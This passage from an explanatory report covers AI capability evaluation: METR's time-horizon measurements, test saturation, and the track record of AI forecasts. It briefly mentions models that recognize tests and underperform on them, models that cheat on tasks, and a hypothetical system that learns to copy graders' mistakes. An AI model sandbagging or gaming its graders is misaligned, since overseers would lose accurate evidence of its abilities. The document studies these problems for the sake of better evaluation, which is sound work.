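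The balance may differ among firms that historians know less about. Kodak, Polaroid and Nokia had large research departments that followed new technology closely and left records of what their staff noticed. Kasper, whose engineers dismissed Canon's machine as a copy, had far fewer resources. Smaller firms that never understood what was replacing them have probably left little evidence of their mistake.

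## When an AI system outgrows its tests

Steven Sasson's 1975 digital camera was so slow, and its pictures so coarse, that Kodak's managers could be sure it would not replace film that year. They had evidence for an upper bound on what the camera could do. People who evaluate AI systems look for the same kind of evidence. For example, before releasing a new model, a developer may want to show that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack by itself.

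To test whether a model could attack a power grid, evaluators give it an easier task that any system capable of the attack should manage, because they can't let it attack a real grid. If the model fails the easier task, it presumably can't carry out the attack either. If it succeeds, the task no longer sets an upper limit on what the model can do. The dangerous ability may still be years away, but evaluators now need a harder task to show that.

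As with the American navy's early experiments on oxygen torpedoes, a failure is also weak evidence of inability unless it followed a proper attempt. The model may have lacked the right tools or enough computing time, and some models recognize tests or perform below their ability on them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares different kinds of tasks by timing people on them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the system should succeed half the time. A task that takes an expert two hours counts as a two-hour task no matter how quickly the AI system finishes it.

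The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took two people 4 hours and 9 hours has a length of 6 hours. When METR has no reliable times for a task, someone estimates its length. The professionals have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the job.

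The AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the length of a task and h is the system's time horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, that is only about 1.2 hours, but the same system would still have a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task.

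The curve averages over tasks that differ greatly. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon summarizes many abilities, so a system may far exceed it on the one that worries an evaluator.

### Why the upper limit ran to 66 hours

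A task helps locate the horizon only if its outcome is in doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test's five longest tasks take 30 hours each and that β is 1. The table shows the best-fitting horizon for each possible result if these five tasks are the only evidence.

| 30-hour tasks solved | Best-fitting horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 7.5 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 20 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 45 hours |
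| 4 of 5 | 120 hours |
| 5 of 5 | no finite value |

One more success raises the estimate from 45 hours to 120, and a second leaves it with no upper limit. A real test also includes shorter tasks, which keep the estimate from falling very low. But it lacks longer tasks that would keep the estimate from rising, so the uncertainty grows mostly upwards.

METR tried to prevent this in January 2026. It expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for recent models (METR, 2026). The following month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

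Cotra, who works at METR, blamed the width of the interval on a nearly saturated test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than 8 hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the interval's upper limit of 66 hours was more than twice as long as any of them.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its published results. In the same update, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For a model in that range, METR could still report a lower bound with some confidence.

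### How much the analysis matters

As fewer tasks remained unsolved, the results became more sensitive to choices that had once made little difference. METR examined several of these choices in March 2026. About 15% of its tasks were public, and leaving them out cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks on improving machine-learning programs, which the model was unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

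In another check, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the model's record. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula can fit such failures only with a shallow curve, which falls to 50% only at longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve stayed high for short tasks and dropped sharply later. This lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

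The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR calculated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably the ones whose lengths people have overestimated most. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

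Most of METR's alternative choices lowered the estimates for recent models, but a correction can also raise them. METR averages completion times only over people who succeeded at a task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also accounted for people who tried and failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

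The estimated rate of progress is much more reliable. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If everyone's times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon moves by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and METR might have introduced one if it gave harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

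*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem in the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

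An evaluator can know the doubling time well and still not know how capable the latest system is. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than three doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is more than a year of progress.

### Writing harder tests

Saturation is common in AI testing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks (standard tests) that large developers had used in their technical reports. The best models had saturated nearly half, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowds of paid workers. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, which is some evidence that models were not just memorizing leaked answers. But developers choose which results to report, so these 60 may not be typical.

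Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had also saturated the company's existing cybersecurity evaluations. The company concluded that it could no longer use them to track the model's progress or rule out advanced abilities. In its own trials, staff had also seen signs of skills the tests did not cover.

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but these cost more to time. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours (50 × 2 × 32). At $300 an hour, that is $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks. If half the attempts fail, collecting the same number of completion times takes roughly twice as long.

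More funding does not remove the delay in building harder tests. Suppose the best system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, doubles every four months. If an evaluator spends a year building tasks eight times as long as the current horizon, the best system at that point will already complete half of them. Testing each new model also takes time. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to run its tasks, repair the ones that break and check whether the model cheated. Its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models that did not yet have a time horizon.

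METR produced longer tasks and published the results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer than the originals. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

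According to Newsroom America, the horizons in METR's original chart doubled every four months. Cotra reports that they doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, so the four-month figure seems to describe only the more recent part of that record. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, and if they are as rough as METR's earlier ones, a fifth of them could be wrong by more than a factor of four. The longer tasks give evaluators room to measure systems more capable than the current best, but the scale is least precise in that range.

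### Work that needs judgment

The November update also included tasks that a computer cannot grade. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass the bar without being worth using. In another task, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

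Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works best where a computer can check the results quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a promising research direction, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

Workplace evidence also shows a gap between tests and jobs. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real work at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its own index of AI ability.

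Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from other test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may account for some of that difference, since METR had not measured those horizons directly. But if even a tenth of the difference is real, a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to less than 4 hours of ordinary work inside OpenAI.

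These results are evidence that a system can saturate a test without being able to do almost anything. For some purposes, they can even restore an upper bound on a system's abilities. For example, a developer worried that a model could replace its research staff can point to research work the model still does badly. The results are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because hacking resembles the tasks on which AI systems have improved fastest. A program written to break into a computer either works or fails, and the attacker finds out at once.

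### From test results to opinions

Anthropic's safety policy called for stricter precautions once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Test results had been enough to rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model met this threshold, and concluded from their answers that it did not.

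The researchers had advantages over any test, because they knew what a junior colleague does all day and had tried to use the model for such work. Their opinion was also better evidence than a sample of 16 might suggest, provided they had formed it independently. If the model did have the ability and each researcher had only a 20% chance of noticing it, the chance that all 16 would miss it would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%.

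But colleagues who use the same model with the same tools and compare notes are not independent observers. If they amount to a single observer, the chance of missing the ability is 80%. They might all have given the model the kind of work that earlier models could do, and never tried it on a whole project. They were also judging their own employer's product, as Maertens judged a cipher for which he was responsible. The 16 may have been right, as the weaknesses of later models at Epoch suggest, but an outsider could not check their result the way a second laboratory can rerun a test.

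An outside organisation can examine a developer's evidence directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of material they cannot see.

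Experiments on people who use AI are another way to measure progress. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

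A task like this is harder to saturate than a pass-or-fail test, because a program can usually be made a little faster. The result shows how much more useful one model was than another on a single task. It does not set an upper limit on what Fable 5 could do in other work or with less human help.

### Answers that nobody can check

A program can pass every automatic check and still be badly written. METR found that AI systems did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. In that case people could see faults that automatic scoring had missed. The more serious difficulty arises when a system's answers are better than those of the experts marking them, because expert grading works only as long as the experts can judge what the system produces.

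Suppose graders judge whether each of 100 arguments is sound, and they are right about 80. A system that judges all 100 correctly will disagree with them on 20 and score 80%. A system that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, will score about 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A system that has learned to copy the graders, mistakes included, will score 100%. Neither the graders nor the developer can tell from these scores that the system with 80% is the one that is always right.

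*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) considers how evaluators could test AI systems if the systems improve so much that people can no longer write questions that separate the best models, supply the correct answers, or follow a complicated solution from beginning to end. It proposes accepting an answer as correct if no critic has convincingly shown that it is wrong.

In one testing method, an AI model sets a question that it must be able to answer itself, another tries to answer it, and others look for errors. If one of these claims to have found an error, a person rules only on the disputed point. In a long proof, this might be whether one line follows from the line before, which someone could decide without understanding the rest. A statistical method similar to the one behind chess ratings then ranks the models by how well they answer and by how hard they can make questions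 that are still solvable. In a mathematics trial with eight leading models, the rankings were stable and agreed with other measures of ability.

Mathematics suits the method because a false proof contains at least one false step that a critic can point to, whereas a poor plan for a research programme may have no single faulty line. An answer also counts as correct if every critic misses its error, and models trained on similar data may miss the same errors. The results only compare the eight models with each other. If all eight became twice as able, their ranking might not change, so it cannot replace an upper bound.

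### A floor without a ceiling

What an observer can distinguish can be described mathematically as a partition, which divides all possible cases into groups. The observer can tell two cases apart only if they are in different groups. An evaluator and the system being evaluated each have their own partition. When the system sees more than the evaluator does, marking its answers lets the evaluator certify a minimum for what the system distinguishes, but never a maximum.

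Suppose medical scans come in four kinds, A, B, C and D. The evaluator can tell an A or a B from a C or a D, but cannot tell A from B, or C from D. The system sorts a large pile of scans, and the evaluator finds that the system never confuses {A, B} with {C, D}. The evaluator can certify that the system makes at least this distinction.

Suppose there are four kinds of scan, and the evaluator can check only whether a system separates kinds A and B from kinds C and D. Four systems would earn the same perfect mark. One separates only the two groups, another also separates A from B, another also separates C from D, and the last distinguishes all four kinds. More scans of the same kinds would not help tell these systems apart, because the evaluator cannot mark the finer distinctions. If each group contained ten kinds of scan instead of two, more than 13 billion ways of dividing them would fit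 the test results equally well.

The argument in this form depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that each distinction is made either perfectly or not at all, which excludes a system that is right 70% of the time. The second is that the evaluator marks answers using only distinctions it can make itself, with no instrument, adviser or later event to reveal the true kind of scan.

METR's upper bounds seem to conflict with the result, because METR concluded from failures that some systems could not do long tasks. METR could conclude this because it assumed that a system unable to complete most 2-hour tasks would also be unable to complete a 20-hour one. The partition argument does not include this assumption, so it allows for a system that misses a distinction obvious to the evaluator but makes many that the evaluator cannot. METR's assumption is reasonable on average, but Opus 4.6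 failed some tasks that take people less than 15 minutes and solved others that take more than 8 hours.

Evaluators can sometimes escape the limit by waiting for an outcome. If patients with A scans fall ill within a year and patients with B scans do not, evaluators can check whether the system's earlier answers separated the two groups. People can also test a forecast, a drug or an engine design without understanding how the system arrived at it. But waiting adds to the recognition lag, and some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. The Inca nobleman who counted Pizarro's men grouped their horses with llamas, and the Inca learned the difference only when Pizarro's horsemen attacked them in the square at Cajamarca.

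## How well forecasts replace tests that have run out

When a test can no longer measure how much the best AI system can do, an evaluator who cannot wait for an outcome can try to predict it. The test's earlier results may still show how fast such systems were improving, and the evaluator can extend that trend to the present. Time horizons seem well suited to this because researchers know their doubling time better than they know the latest model's horizon. The evaluator must still decide which trend to extend and whether it will last.

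### Guessing where a series is going

People are bad at extending exponential growth by intuition. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach roughly 22,000. Someone who kept adding the last yearly rise, 93, would answer 613. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. They underestimated more when the series grew faster, and they did so with graphs as well as numbers. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

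Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found a related error in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). An American survey had asked people how much in total they would expect to repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what yearly interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35%, not the 20% given by dividing $200 by $1,000, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Nearly everyone named a rate that was too low, and households with larger errors tended to borrow more and save less.

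Instead of guessing, professional forecasters can plot a series of measurements on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, and extend the line. Their past AI forecasts can be used to judge how much this helps.

### The record on AI

In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened on the first 38 questions to be settled. Four concerned AI, and the table shows the average chance each group gave to the actual result.

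| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results in the table were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in language models contributed to all of them, so the superforecasters may have made one large error instead of four.

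The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they evidently did not underrate new technology in general. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 60 times the true amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, although many questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a rule.

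The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had run an earlier forecasting contest on two of these tests in 2021, and a follow-up for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters made the same mistake both times, underestimating AI progress.

The largest error concerned mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert in a different group gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. A constant chance of about 6% a year would produce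 that figure.

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best AI system would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, but they were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

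### An old growth rate

In spring 2026 the same panel answered questions about METR's time horizons. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

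Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every 216 days. That is close to the historical doubling time for METR's horizons, which ryan_greenblatt (2025) put at about 210 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025. The same post put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, which would have taken the horizon to 5.6 hours by the end of the year. The comparison is rough because those doubling times probably describe 50% horizons.

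The panel's longer forecasts are harder to explain. The median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2028, which is about what linear growth from 1.5 hours through 3.5 hours would give. The median expert said 2030, later than linear growth would imply. Exponential growth bias could explain the superforecasters' answer but not the experts', unless the experts also expected progress to slow down.

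### Cotra's revision

Cotra allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend and was still surprised. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

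The next month, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. To go from 12 hours to 100 by December, the horizon would have to double about every three and a half months, whereas the January median had implied a doubling time of nearly six months.

Cotra also had a new argument for faster growth. People can't usefully share the fixing of one bug, because each step depends on the last, but they can divide a month-long project into parts. A system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects by giving parts to copies of itself, and its measured horizon could then rise faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task.

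The evidence for the revision was weaker than the jump from 5 hours to 12 suggests, because the interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours. Cotra relied partly on other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The new forecast is also hard to score, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using. In March, Cotra still put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, but no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out.

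### Forecasts that ran ahead

Some well-informed forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of the scenario's writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario's progress was taking about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the figure to 75%.

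AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025. The actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, grew about as fast as the scenario's underlying model predicted, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the overall score depends on how they weighted them, but they had written down enough numbers for others to check.

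Greenblatt thought it plausible that METR's 50% horizon would reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours about six months later, by METR's central estimate.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, four had set their dates too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the most prominent public predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Surveys that report medians leave out the extremes, so it isn't surprising that their errors run in the opposite direction.

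### Developers who expected to be faster

People can misjudge AI's usefulness even in work they do every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. For nearly all of the 246 real tasks the programmers listed, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

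Developers in a study by Becker and colleagues predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Economists predicted 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Their projects were large and had strict standards, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other work or later models. The mistaken belief may matter more to evaluators than the slowdown, because Anthropic relied on its researchers' impressions when its tests ran out.

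METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that the trial no longer gave a reliable estimate of how AI affected developers' speed. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less among the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they withheld some tasks for the same reason.

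If AI saves 60% of the time on 40 of 100 equally long tasks and none on the others, the true saving is 24%. If developers keep half of those 40 tasks out of the trial, it will measure only 15%. METR (2026) therefore thought its estimates were probably too low, and judged that AI was likely helping developers more than it had in early 2025. It proposed experiments in which everyone does the same task, the design it used in its November pilot comparing two Claude models.

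Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

When AI makes programmers more productive, their firm's output may not rise as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised output. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues spent longer reviewing code and sent more of it back. Forecasts of a firm's output based on its programmers' speed will therefore be too high.

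### Naam's objection

Naam argued in November 2026 that forecasts based on METR's chart make a similar error. Naam extrapolated from other test scores to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes.

Naam lists three replies from critics: the composite of test scores behind the extrapolation may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some tasks may be impossible. A lead for Anthropic could explain part of the factor of 133, which compares the best model anywhere with OpenAI's own work, but not the factor of 33 that Naam found in a like-for-like comparison.

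Impossible tasks could greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, as before, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If 15% of the tasks at work are impossible whatever their length, for example because a file is missing, its 80% horizon falls to about 7 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon.

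METR (2026) had already reported a large gap between kinds of work in January. Time horizons for tasks that involve using a computer screen visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. METR also noted that it mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. Progress on these tasks could easily be faster than on a random sample of office work.

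A forecaster needs to know whether the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work is constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, the horizon for ordinary work follows the same path as the one for METR's tasks, about 20 months later. If the horizon for ordinary work grows more slowly, the delay keeps increasing. Naam argues that it does grow more slowly, but the evidence from OpenAI covers only June to October, too short a record to settle the question. Naam's case against using the chart to describe present-day work is strong.

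### Whether the curve is bending

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge and colleagues argued that METR's results fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. They also argued that the curve's steepest point had already passed.

On a simple sigmoid with ceiling L, a quantity y grows at a proportional rate of

k(1 − y/L).

An exponential curve and a logistic sigmoid can fit the same history and give very different forecasts. When the logistic curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start, a change that noisy measurements can easily hide.

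The claim that the steepest point had passed is easier to test, because a simple sigmoid is steepest at half its ceiling. If horizons in hours had passed that point when the record was about 5 hours, they could never exceed about 10 hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, though its interval included lower values. The doubling of the 80% horizon that spring is further evidence against an early ceiling. The curve could still be a sigmoid with a much higher ceiling, or a series of sigmoids in which a new training method brings further gains as those from an older one run out.

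The trend could also accelerate. In an assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

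### New numbers and new methods

Since 2021, typical forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on problems with checkable answers. Overestimates have been more common in predictions of how AI would change a job or a particular piece of work. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, since most forecasters underestimated it. All of this evidence comes from a few years of unusually fast progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the field still has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

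Todd is the clearest example of a forecaster who changed method. His early forecasts often assumed a rate between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts have been more accurate since. Cotra changed the assumed growth rate and the argument behind it, and METR redesigned its experiment.

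Large surveys mostly provide updated estimates. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys, AI researchers brought forward their median date for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years, to 2047. They brought forward their median date for the full automation of labour by 48 years, but only to 2116. The second question also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but the 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording.

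Updating a forecast with the latest measurement, but not changing the method, corrects only the previous error. Suppose a forecaster starts from the latest measurement every January and assumes that horizons double every seven months when they actually double every four. The forecaster will expect horizons to grow 3.3-fold over the year, but they will grow eightfold, so the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 every December.

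## Signs that a system has moved beyond its evaluators' reach

A capability gap too large for the available tests to measure may still show up in forecasts, in training records, or in the way a developer argues that its model is safe. For example, if a forecaster's estimates are too low by the same factor every December, the next one will probably be too low as well. An evaluator can use evidence like this without knowing what the latest system can do.

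| Sign | Mistake it guards against | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes keep landing above the forecast range | Correcting the last number but not the method | Standard statistics, but a short record on AI |
| A measure of training progress leaves its trend | Watching only scores that stay flat until a threshold | Worked in small models, new for large ones |
| Safety claims rest on opinion where they once rested on tests | Losing an upper bound without noticing | Only proposed |
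| Graders disagree, or cannot grade without AI | Mistaking the graders' limits for the system's | Only proposed |
| The system gets results that no test asked for | Taking human failure as the limit of the possible | Only proposed |
| Every success needs a new excuse | Dismissing weak reports one at a time | Only proposed, with historical examples |

Nobody has measured how often any of these signs gives a false alarm about a large AI system.

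### Surprises that all point the same way

An 80% forecast interval normally leaves a 10% chance above its upper end and 10% below its lower end. If a forecaster's intervals are sound and the outcomes are independent, the chance that five or more of eight outcomes land above the upper end is

56 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9³ + smaller terms ≈ 0.0004,

or about 0.04%. An evaluator need not wait for five. Two or more surprises on the high side would happen 19% of the time by chance, but three or more only 4% of the time. If the forecaster's method is so far behind that half of all outcomes exceed the range, three or more of the eight will do so 86% of the time.

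The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the eight outcomes are independent. One new model can settle several questions at once, and if all eight outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of eight surprises would be 10%. Counting surprises by model generation instead of by question would reduce this problem, as would choosing questions about largely unrelated abilities.

The evaluator also needs the complete list of forecasts, written down beforehand, because people remember the ones that failed badly. A little evidence suggests that a run of surprises predicts more of them, since the forecasters in both of Steinhardt's contests erred in the same direction. Forecasts about test scores and forecasts about real work have mostly erred in opposite directions, so a tally that mixes them could hide the errors in both.

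### Log-perplexity

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers measure how badly a model still does this on text it has not seen. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take its negative natural logarithm, and average over the text:

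log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

This average is also called the loss. A token that the model gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the sum, one it gave 50% adds 0.69, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot.

OpenAI published its own record in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that most other techniques only harness it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wanted developers to adopt the loss as a shared measure. The levels below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a fuller Chinese account, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). The middle column converts each level into a typical probability for the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming OpenAI averaged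 over tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
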